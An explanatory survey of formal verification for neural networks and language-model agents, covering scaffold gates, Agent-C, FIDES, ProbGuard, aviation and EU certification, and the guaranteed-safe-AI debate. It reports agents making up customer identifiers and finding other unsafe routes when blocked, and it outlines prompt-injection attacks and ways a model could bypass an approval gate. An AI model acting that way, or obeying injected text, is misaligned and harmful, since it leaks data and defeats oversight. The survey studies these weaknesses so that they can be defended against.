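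In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature accounted for only about 30% of the total feature input to a neuron on average. The errors from the other features were too large for a useful bound on the whole model, although the researchers found one for a single layer. Training the crosscoder to favour one feature per neuron raised the share to 60%, and it still described the model's activity almost as accurately. Raising the share to 80% increased the crosscoder's error by 20%. How separable a network appears therefore depends partly on how its activity is described, but the remaining interactions still prevent a proof for the whole model.

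Other methods look for circuits, small parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. Hadad and colleagues use verification tools to find circuits that provably agree with the full network over a continuous range of inputs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), these methods and compact proofs still work only on small models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove narrower claims, such as that the parts of the input receiving the most attention stay the same when the input changes slightly.

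A transformer is divided into blocks, each with its own weights, but every block reads from and adds to a shared set of numbers called the residual stream. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 768 of these numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). As with BDI plans that share one belief base, a tool that checks one block has to account for what the other blocks might add to the stream.

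Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose checking language models one block at a time. A tool would assume a range of inputs for each block, calculate the possible outputs, and check that these fit within the range assumed for the next block. This is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, and it isn't yet feasible for a whole model. For one of GPT-2's middle layers, the range they could handle was about a fifth of the necessary size.

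Ladner and Althoff also examined networks that stand in for parts of a language model and represent their activity with readable features. These features would be attractive predicates, but they can change even when a sentence keeps its meaning. Ladner and Althoff listed the 20 strongest features before and after a change in wording, then measured the overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. For one kind of stand-in for GPT-2, replacing a single word with a synonym could reduce the overlap to 27% in the worst layer, and rephrasing the whole sentence could reduce it to 5%. The features of the newer Gemma 2 2B were more stable, with 62% and 33% for the same kind of stand-in.

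Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction after 21% of the single-word replacements. But the stand-ins also became less accurate in later layers. Retraining one of them reduced the proven limit on its error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably stayed active under small changes to the input.

### How large are the networks that tools can check?

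The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) gives an idea of the scale that researchers are working on. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list networks with these numbers of parameters (mostly weights):

| Network | Task | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | about 4,000 |
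| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | about 13,000 |
| Vision transformers | Recognizing images | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| CIFAR-100 networks | Recognizing images | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
| VGGNet16 | Recognizing images | 138 million |

The competition set these networks as test problems, and the tools do not necessarily solve every query about them. By comparison, Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and more than ten million times as many as the vision transformers.

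Parameter count is only part of the difficulty. The queries about VGGNet16 concern small changes to particular images, sometimes to a single pixel. The vision transformers have only two or three layers because their designers kept them small enough that verification tools might be able to handle them. Even on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, left 2,994 of 60,000 queries undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

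The safeNLP problems involve language, including questions to medical chatbots. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the sentence using 30 numbers derived from that list. The tools check whether the small network gives the right answer for every point in a box around the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases. Such a network has been proposed to screen what reaches a larger model. The proof covers only the small network's answers inside the box, so a new paraphrase whose numbers fall outside it could still get through.

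## What can be proved about agents built on language models?

Verification tools cannot yet handle a whole language model, but the model is only one part of an agent. The rest is the scaffold, ordinary code that gives the model its tools, memory and permissions. The model only produces text, and when that text requests a tool call, such as reading a file or sending a message, the scaffold carries out or refuses the call and returns the result to the model. Every action with an effect outside the conversation goes through this code, which engineers can check with the methods they use for other software.

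Verifiers can soundly treat the language model as a component that may output anything at any time. In this abstraction, each of the language model's steps can lead to any tool call the scaffold recognizes. The real language model makes only some of these calls, so the abstraction is an over-approximation. If the scaffold is safe under this abstraction, it is safe with any language model.

### An e-mail agent with a gate

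Consider an agent that reads files and sends e-mails for an employee. Its scaffold records three yes-or-no facts, all "no" at the start:

- private: the agent has read a file labelled private.
- approved: the user has approved sending.
- sent: the latest action sent a message outside the company.

The scaffold updates them as follows:

- READ: if the file is labelled private, then private := yes. In any case, sent := no.
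- APPROVE: if the user clicks the approval button, then approved := yes and sent := no.
- SEND: if private = no or approved = yes, then send the message and set sent := yes.
- OTHER: for any other action, sent := no.

The condition on SEND is the gate. The property to prove is that the agent sends nothing outside without approval after it has read private data, so the bad state has private = yes, approved = no and sent = yes. The fact "sent" describes only the latest action, because a message sent before the private read does no harm.

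The full state of this agent includes the whole conversation and the contents of every file. Grouping states by the three facts leaves eight abstract states, and the box may request READ, SEND or OTHER in any of them. SEND sets "sent" to yes, and every other action sets it to no. SEND runs only if private = no or approved = yes, and it changes neither fact, so it cannot lead to the bad state. A model checker would find that the agent can reach every abstract state except the bad one.

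The proof uses no facts about the language model, so it still holds if a malicious e-mail takes control of the model or the company replaces it with a newer one. However, the gate also stops harmless messages. For example, an agent that has read a private calendar needs approval even to send a thank-you note.

The proof depends on the code around the model. If the agent has a tool that runs arbitrary programs, the model could use it to open its own network connection and bypass the gate. If the model could set "approved" itself by reporting that the user had agreed, the box would do so, and the proof would fail. The proof also depends on the files being labelled correctly. If someone labels a salary list as public, "private" stays at no after the agent reads it, and the gate lets the agent send the list to anyone.

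The property may also be weaker than the designer intended. One click on the approval button allows every later message, including messages about private files that the agent had not read when the user clicked. If every private read also reset "approved" to no, the user would have to approve again after each one.

### Where refinement stalls

Suppose the designer also wants to prove that the agent never sends a misleading summary. The abstract model contains a path on which the agent reads a public report, writes a false summary and sends it. The language model might never do this, in which case the path is a false alarm.

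*A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that refinement removes a false alarm only by proving that one of the alarm's steps cannot occur in the real system. An SMT solver can prove this for steps in the scaffold's code, but here the step to exclude is the model writing a false summary. The proof would have to cover every conversation in the abstract state and, if the model samples its output, every output it could produce. A thousand accurate summaries of the same report would be good evidence that the model summarizes that report accurately, but they would not prove that a false summary is impossible.

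The property is also hard to state because the tool would need a predicate for "misleading", and no formula over the scaffold's variables expresses it. Even with a workable definition, the box could still produce a summary that was misleading by that definition.

The designer can change the agent instead of the abstraction, for example by making the scaffold block any summary containing a number that isn't in the report. The property "every number in a sent summary appears in the report" would then hold whatever the model does. This property is narrower, since a summary can mislead even with correct numbers.

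Counterexamples can guide such changes too. *AutoCedar* (2026) presents a system in which a language model drafts access-control rules and a verifier checks each draft. When a draft fails, the system returns the failure to the model, which writes a new draft. This loop corrects the rules themselves, whereas CEGAR corrects a simplified model of a program and leaves the program unchanged. Also unlike in CEGAR, a new draft can bring back an error that an earlier one had fixed, but the system accepts only drafts that pass every check.

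### State machines built from workflows and plans

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents. It rates the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims at the lowest level of certainty, mostly because each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

Some of these systems apply model checking before the agent runs. AgentVerify uses a finite state machine in which the language model is a component that may give any answer, much like the box in the e-mail example. AgentProof extracts a graph of possible steps from agents built with four common frameworks and checks it against rules about the order of steps. In a test on 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% violated a rule requiring human approval. Checking a graph of up to 5,000 nodes took less than a second.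 A successful check is a proof about the graph. It happens before deployment, so it blocks no tasks while the agent runs.

Dantas and colleagues point out that such tools need a fixed graph, while many agents choose their next step as they run. The e-mail proof avoids this problem because it covers every order of tool calls, but it can establish only properties that the gate enforces.

Another approach checks a language model's plan for a task. Ramani and colleagues have a language model translate the plan into a state machine and the requirement into temporal logic, then run a model checker. With GPT-5, the method classified plans as conforming or not with an F1 score of 96.3%. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of relevant cases that are found. Although the method includes a model checker, this score is a test result, because nobody has verified that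 the state machines match the plans. The agent may also depart from its plan.

A formal translation can be well formed and still have the wrong meaning. On a benchmark that asks for formal descriptions of planning problems, 96.1% of GPT-4o's answers were well formed, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Newer models may do better, but a proof about a wrong translation doesn't show that the agent meets the original requirement.

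### Rules enforced before each tool call

A scaffold can also check each tool call just before carrying it out. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which does this with an SMT solver. A developer writes rules about the order of calls and the data in them. For an online shop, one rule lets the agent look up an order only after it has identified the customer by e-mail address, and only if that customer owns the order.

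Agent-C keeps a record of all calls so far. When the model proposes a new one, Agent-C adds it to the record and uses the solver to check whether the result still satisfies the rules. If the solver doesn't confirm this, Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again. It can go back to the start of the rejected call and generate a different one if the model is open-weight, but it has to prompt the model again if the model is behind a company's server. After a set number of failures, the model receives an error message instead.

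This gives a guarantee for rules of the form "A before B" if the code and the facts it reads from the shop's database are correct. Rules of the form "after A, eventually B" are harder to guarantee. Agent-C can require an agent that opens a file to close it later, but cannot force the model to do so. If the model ends the session first, Agent-C reports an error.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Every model using Agent-C followed the rules in 100% of cases, as expected if the system is implemented correctly. The open-weight models averaged 38% without safeguards, 74% with DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the judge, and 82% with AgentSpec, another system of coded rules.

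Agent-C raised the share of tasks completed within the rules from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5 and from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because a rejected call often led the model to a permitted one. This measure counts a task completed by breaking a rule as a failure, so it doesn't show how many such completions Agent-C prevented.

One of the printed formulas does not fully enforce the policy it is meant to express. The shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but the formula accepts the original method or any payment name containing "gift_card". It does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so Agent-C would allow a refund to somebody else's gift card unless another part of the system does.

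The results are much worse when a language model does the checking. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In each test, the same model planned, acted and judged its own proposed actions against the rules. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the scaffold carried out the last one anyway.

The judge intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke a rule, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. Dantas and colleagues treat this as the field's most important finding about enforcement, and attribute it to agents finding other unsafe routes when one is blocked. However, safe completions were already rare without the judge:

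| Model and setting | Completed, no judge | Of which safely | Completed, with judge | Of which safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

(All figures are shares of all tasks.) The judge therefore reduced the number of completed tasks only slightly, but it also made few of them safe. It increased the amount of text the models processed by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8. Forced acceptance made little difference because it affected only 28 episodes.

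Most violations involved made-up identifiers. In one case, a customer declined to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it. GPT-OSS-20B used identifiers without a proper source in 93.7% of its shop episodes, so the 94% interception rate can hardly have included most of them. Sah and colleagues propose that ordinary code should reject any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. The e-mail gate is a similar rule, because it also depends only on recorded facts.

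### Labels that follow the data

The e-mail gate becomes very restrictive once the agent has read a single private file. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a more precise system, FIDES, which attaches two labels to each piece of data. One lists who may read it, and the other records whether it comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines data, the result's labels combine the restrictions of all the sources. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text based on both.

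FIDES gives the language model's reply the combined labels of everything in the model's input. This is cautious because the reply may depend on only one sentence of the input, but nobody can prove which one. The scaffold checks the labels before each tool call. For example, it can require that everyone who receives a message is allowed to read the data in it, and that no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it.

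With these labels alone, a single untrusted e-mail would block most later actions. FIDES therefore stores such text in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. When the text needs to be read, a separate model without tools processes it and puts its answer in another variable. For example, to summarize three e-mails and post the result in a chat, the main model calls the tools in the right order without receiving either the e-mails or the summary. If the main model needs information from the text, such as whether an e-mail requests a meeting, the scaffold can limit the answer to yes or no, which leaves little room for hidden instructions.

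Costa and colleagues prove that this scaffold prevents forbidden data from being copied directly into places where an outsider can read it. The proof does not cover indirect leaks. If the agent posts a public message only when a private file mentions a merger, posting the message reveals information about the file, even if the text is harmless. They consider a rule against all such leaks too restrictive, because it would block almost every public action after a private read.

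They also describe an attack that their policy does not stop. An e-mail can contain instructions that make the separate model write an empty summary, which the agent then posts. The decision to post depended only on trusted text, so the labels satisfy the policy. A stricter policy could require the summary itself to be based on trusted text, but that would rule out summarizing e-mails from strangers.

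The check on trusted influence is also weaker than the e-mail gate because it can allow a harmful action if the main model misunderstands a trusted request. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states the usual assumption for such systems, that the user, the main model and the tools' code are all trusted.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks that hide instructions in data. Using GPT-4o without label checks, a basic agent fell for 152 attacks. With the checks, neither the basic agent nor FIDES fell for any, after the researchers corrected cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The checks were expensive in completed tasks, measured here without attacks:

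| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the basic agent's task completion rate fell from 84% to 42%, while FIDES completed 50% of tasks. With o1, a model better at multi-step reasoning, FIDES's lead over the basic agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Some losses are intentional. For instance, many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

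The perfect score against attacks depended on good labels. The researchers labeled as untrusted every data field that any attack in the benchmark used. A company would have to label its data without knowing which fields an attack will use.

Labels also need to last as long as the data. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases them at the end of each run. If the agent saves a note based on a malicious e-mail and reads it the next day, the note is no longer labeled as untrusted. The e-mail gate has the same weakness if "private" resets to "no" in each new session. The proof then covers only a single session, and the agent can send out private text that it saved in an earlier one.

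Newer systems are designed to leave fewer tasks unfinished. When an action would break a rule, *APPA* (2026) has the agent look for a permitted way to continue instead of stopping. The paper proves several core properties, including that untrusted data stays within set boundaries. In tests, the agents completed 64% to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected episodes. If those episodes were a random sample of future use, we could be 95% confident that attacks would succeed less than about 0.23% of the time. But attackers look for cases the tests missed, so the proofs are more useful against them than the test results.

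### Markov chains learned from past runs

Some risks build up over many steps, and blocking the last step may be too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that leaves the kitchen while the stove is on. Each action is harmless on its own, but the danger grows the longer the robot stays away. ProbGuard is designed to predict such risks.

ProbGuard uses predicate abstraction, with predicates such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away too long". A domain expert defines which abstract states are unsafe. ProbGuard then records runs of the agent and counts how often each abstract state follows another. For example, the state with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen occurred 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 times, so the estimated probability of that step is 31/184, or about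 17%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one.

Rare steps may be missing from the recorded runs. ProbGuard can allow for this by adding one to the count of each step that an expert considers possible. If state i occurred nᵢ times, was followed by state j nᵢⱼ times, and has kᵢ possible successors, the estimate is

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ).

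While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up the probability that it will never reach an unsafe state from its current one. If this falls below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The results for a household agent based on GPT-4o mini were:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
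| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but it also kept the agent from finishing about five in six of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. A warning prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs and preserved most of the completed tasks.

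Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a self-driving system that does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no alarms on the safe runs they tried, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before a violation. At 0.7, the longest warning rose to 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe run, so the extra time is of little use.

Given enough recorded runs, ProbGuard can in principle guarantee with 95% confidence that its estimate is within 0.1 of the true probability. This takes between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving, and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household agent. The experiments used only 30 runs per scenario or task, so the guarantee does not cover their results.

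More runs would not correct a poor choice of predicates. In the delivery robot's abstract model, the state "away" contains both (99, 1), where the robot has plenty of charge, and (1, 2), where it is about to be stranded. A Markov chain over these states would assign both the same risk. Adding a predicate that compares charge with distance would separate them. This is abstraction refinement, which Wang, Poskitt and colleagues list as future work. Even then, the chain would describe how the agent usually behaves, whereas ordinary predicate abstraction supports proofs because it includes every possible step, however rare.

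### Refinement on a small language model

At least one paper has applied CEGAR's basic idea directly to language models. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) studies small models that produce short technical sequences. Its main example is a four-layer version of GPT-2 that plans how to manufacture a part. The model has a vocabulary of 53 tokens, and there are only 7,840 possible parts.

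For each part, the tool builds a tree of possible outputs. From each partial output, it follows every next token with a probability of at least 0.5%. It cuts off the other tokens, along with any path whose total probability becomes very small, and adds up the probability lost. If the kept branches give probability P to a particular kind of complete output, and the total probability cut off is L, the true probability of that kind of output lies between P and P + L. This range is proved for the given model and input.

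Refinement restores the cut branches that carry the most probability, which narrows the range. Ordinary CEGAR works in the opposite direction, starting from an over-approximation. This tree contains only outputs the model can produce, so any violation in it is real, but the branches that remain cut off may contain others.

The best-trained version of the model got every test case right. On average, complete plans in the tree accounted for 0.974 of the probability, and the remaining 0.026 was lost to cut-offs. On a sample of 50 parts, five rounds of refinement reduced the median lost probability from 0.027 to 0.021. Even with much lower cut-offs, about 0.019 was still lost, spread over many very unlikely outputs. For the version trained on the least data, refinement reduced the lost probability only from 0.929 to 0.919.

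One requirement was that shaping steps come before finishing steps. In the better-trained versions, no branch in any tree violated this. Spieker and colleagues caution that this does not prove violations impossible. For the best version, their bound implies only that the probability of a violation is at most 0.026 on average. The method doesn't intervene in the model's work, so it doesn't reduce the number of tasks the model completes.

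Another experiment used a model with 87 million parameters that writes chemical formulas as text. The model had a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens, and its outputs were limited to 20 tokens. The trees averaged 13,150 states, and building one took about eight minutes. Each tree covers a single prompt. An e-mail agent may write hundreds of tokens before it requests a tool call, and its prompts include messages from strangers, which nobody can list in advance.

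## What would a safety certificate for a deployed agent have to cover?

In this field, "certificate" can mean either a proof that another program can check, such as the formula b ≥ d for the delivery robot, or an authority's approval. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes certification in the second sense as a legal rather than scientific assessment. An independent body decides whether a system complies with regulations, usually by consulting standards, in which experts explain how to show compliance.

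A program can confirm almost instantly that b ≥ d proves the robot's model safe. An authority deciding whether to let the robot into a hospital would also need evidence that:

- the property expresses what people mean by "safe"
- the model of the environment allows everything that can happen
- the agent's beliefs match the world
- the robot runs the program that the engineers verified
- the verification tool is correct.

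If any of these is false, the robot can be dangerous even though it has a valid proof.

### What the property leaves out

The robot's property rules out only one thing, the battery being empty when the robot is away from the charger, so a robot that parks in front of a fire exit with a half-full battery satisfies it. Fisher and colleagues explain that such requirements are easy to miss because regulators never had to write them down for people. For example, no rule tells pilots to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because any pilot would notice if one came off. An autonomous system needs explicit instructions to treat a missing wing as a fault.

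A rule can also be right in normal conditions and wrong in an emergency. Fisher and colleagues describe a failing drone that can either cross a virtual fence around unpopulated land or crash in a populated area. It should warn air traffic control and cross the fence. A drone proven never to cross the fence would crash in the populated area instead.

Some properties don't exclude any behaviour. *Containment Verification* (2026), which presents proofs about the software framework around AI agents, describes a specification that passes the verifier and three other checks but leaves the safety-relevant actions unmonitored. This could happen to the e-mail agent if its property referred to files labelled "confidential" while the scaffold used the label "private". The paper proposes checking beforehand that each safety claim applies to at least one reachable situation.

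### A slope in the corridor

The robot's proof assumes that every step uses one unit of charge. Suppose the last step before the charger is uphill and uses two. The robot drives out to (50, 50), turns back and reaches (1, 1). HOME applies there, and in the model it leads to (0, 0). But the robot needs two units and has only one, so it is stranded just short of its charger, even though no rule has changed and the proof is still valid for the model.

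A more cautious model would let any step use one or two units. In that model, the original program is unsafe, and the designer could change the rules as follows:

- OUT applies if b > 2d + 3.
- HOME applies if d > 0 and b ≤ 2d + 3.

The new invariant is b ≥ 2d. OUT applies only if b is at least 2d + 4, so at least 2(d + 1) units remain after the step. HOME uses at most two units and brings the robot one step closer, so it also preserves the invariant.

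The extra caution makes the robot turn back after 33 steps instead of 50 on a level floor. If the model set no limit on the charge a step could use, no trip would be provably safe.

### Beliefs, code and tools

Suppose the robot measures its distance by counting wheel turns. If its wheels slip on a wet floor on the way home, it may count three steps it never made. It then believes d = 0 and tries to charge, although it is still three steps from the charger. A proof about the robot's decisions given its beliefs would still hold.

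Authorities may also need to know why an agent acted as it did. Fisher and colleagues distinguish a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit from one that speeds because it believes this is the only way to avoid an accident. An investigator could read these beliefs directly from a BDI agent.

The deployed program can differ from the verified one in small but important ways. The robot's one-neuron network scores OUT with max(b − d − 1, 0) and HOME with 0.5. Suppose an engineer converts the network to whole numbers for a cheaper chip, and the conversion rounds 0.5 down to 0. At (50, 50), both actions then score 0. If the chip breaks ties in favour of OUT, the robot drives on to (49, 51) and can no longer get home.

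*Containment Verification* proves safety for a state machine that represents the framework, and states that the proof does not cover the running Python code. The state machine also leaves out timing, hardware behaviour and what happens when several processes run at once. The paper recommends combining the proof with other protections, such as isolating the agent from the rest of the computer.

Verification tools have bugs too, as the 2026 software verification competition showed. If a typo changed OUT's condition to b ≥ d, and a faulty solver wrongly reported that the rule still preserves the invariant b ≥ d, the tool would declare the robot safe even though OUT can take it from (50, 50) to (49, 51). A second, independent checker would probably catch the solver's error.

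### What aviation rules ask of a proof

Aviation authorities already have rules for proofs about ordinary software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept DO-178C as a standard for aircraft software. Its supplement DO-333 covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques such as model checking. Brown, Delseny and colleagues describe the effort to draft this guidance so that formal methods would become a recognized approach.

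The rules require soundness. *Relation to safety standards*, a page by the verification-tool vendor AbsInt, quotes the definition that a sound method "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". Predicate abstraction can meet this requirement, but the Markov chains that ProbGuard learns from recorded runs cannot.

A proof about source code also has to hold for the program that the computer executes. Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, describes a process for replacing some tests with proofs in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. For these proofs to count, the applicant has to show that translating the code preserves the proven properties.

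Neural networks don't fit these rules well. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that conventional testing measures how much of the code the tests have run. Every input to a neural network involves every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

EASA therefore asks for "learning assurance", evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. One objective is to provide quantifiable bounds on how well a network will perform on new inputs. Developers can support this with tests and theoretical analysis, and EASA is exploring formal methods as another acceptable kind of evidence. In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and Collins Aerospace used formal methods to check a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last. They concluded that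 the tools could support several certification objectives but needed to scale better.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first exclude machine learning from components at its two highest assurance levels, A and B, where failures have the most serious consequences. It will also accept only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, which rules out policies trained by reinforcement learning.

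The FAA works through individual projects. One involves a small neural network from Collins that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a function at the low level D because the pilot always makes the decision. The FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance, including a description of the network and its intended use, details of its training data, and test results.

In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that extends its coverage to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which could include BDI agents) and systems that operate without a person present. EASA had already proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation.

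### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as risk management, accuracy, robustness and human oversight, but it does not specifically require a formal proof. Whether these requirements apply to an agent depends mainly on its use. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk, while one that sorts an employee's e-mail probably would not.

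These obligations do not apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| High-risk system | Obligations apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
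| Systems embedded in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply. Those standards could determine how much a proof counts toward compliance. A draft from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC also includes formal methods in its guidance on verifying AI systems.

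For aviation, the Act works through the sector's own rules. EASA (2026) describes its November 2025 proposal as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In this paper, written for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA also suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, such as what the system should not be used for and how the operator will detect unexpected behaviour after deployment.

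### Assessing an agent like a pilot

Fisher and colleagues wrote their framework in 2020, when few standards dealt with autonomy. They divide an autonomous system into three layers:

- Reactions keep the system under control from moment to moment, like an autopilot.
- Rules determine what it should do in normal situations, like the rules of the air.
- Principles guide it when no rule fits or when it may have to break one, like a pilot's good judgement.

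Each layer needs different evidence. The delivery robot's steering along a corridor is a reaction, which engineers could test in simulation. OUT, HOME and CHARGE are rules, which suit model checking. Deciding whether to block a doorway during a fire calls for principles. Researchers have model-checked BDI agents that reason explicitly about ethical principles, but someone still has to choose and rank the principles.

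Fisher and colleagues suggest that an authority work out what to check by starting with the licence a person needs for the same job. A pilot's written exam, for example, tests knowledge of the rules. A program could memorize the answers without being able to apply them, so assessors should test it in scenarios or verify its rules formally. They should also look for qualities that examiners assume a person has, such as common sense and a wish to survive.

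It is unclear whether any authority has approved an agent because a model checker verified it. Fisher and colleagues report that model checkers have verified air traffic control systems, wheel brakes, full-scale communication protocols and, in research, BDI agents. But verification is not approval, and Fisher and colleagues considered existing regulations unsuitable for autonomous systems. Conventional certification often assumes that engineers can list every hazard in advance and that the list never changes. That assumption is hard to defend for an agent that works among people or continues to learn.

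### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a way to get formal guarantees for far more powerful AI systems. The approach has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system can affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee must be quantitative, but it can be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible.

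Critics object mainly to the world model. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, measuring the state of the world accurately enough to prove strong guarantees would be very difficult. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar argument about proposals that depend on a formal model of biology, and compares asking for such a model to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

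Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs only enough detail for the specification and the intended use, and that where possible it should over-approximate what could happen. The robot's cautious model does this. It allows each step to use one or two units, without modelling the physics of slopes or wheels. But somebody still has to know that no step can use three units.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents could learn world models from experience, measure how much these models simplify reality, and correct them over time. The paper cites early results but presents the full combination as a vision. A model's measured error in familiar situations is also weak evidence of its error in situations the agent has never encountered.

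Language models can already write formal models, but not reliably accurate ones. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) gave five language models descriptions of nine simple games and asked each to write a formal model of every game three times. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict check that they ran and were consistent, but only 28 exactly matched the structure of the researchers' own models.

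Many of the errors were additions. Extra transitions do little harm in a safety proof, but missing ones can hide a real danger. Even the best language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced on average only 56% of the structure in the researchers' models. These figures may overstate the problem, because the score also drops when a language model reasonably describes a game in more or less detail than the researchers did, and because the researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning. But a hospital corridor lacks the known rules of a game, so the problem may be worse there.

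The dispute is also about competition. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports formally verified software but argues that restricting AI to such uses would be uncompetitive and would not replace other safety work. To deal with this, the talk *Provably Safe AI* proposes a law banning artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as drug companies cannot sell medicines without them. But the bounds for medicines come from clinical trials, so the comparison supports requiring strong evidence more than requiring proofs.

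### What the Safeguarded AI programme has done so far

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), may be the largest test of these ideas. Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. Its aim at the start, in 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical areas, such as balancing an electricity grid. Another aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

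ARIA has since changed the plan twice. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled a competition to fund specialized AI for the programme because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have most of the necessary skills. The £18 million set aside for specialized AI went mainly towards tools for writing and checking proofs.

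ARIA then cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, states that rapid progress had disproved one of the programme's hypotheses, that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. The programme's new director, Ammann, also writes in the plan that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

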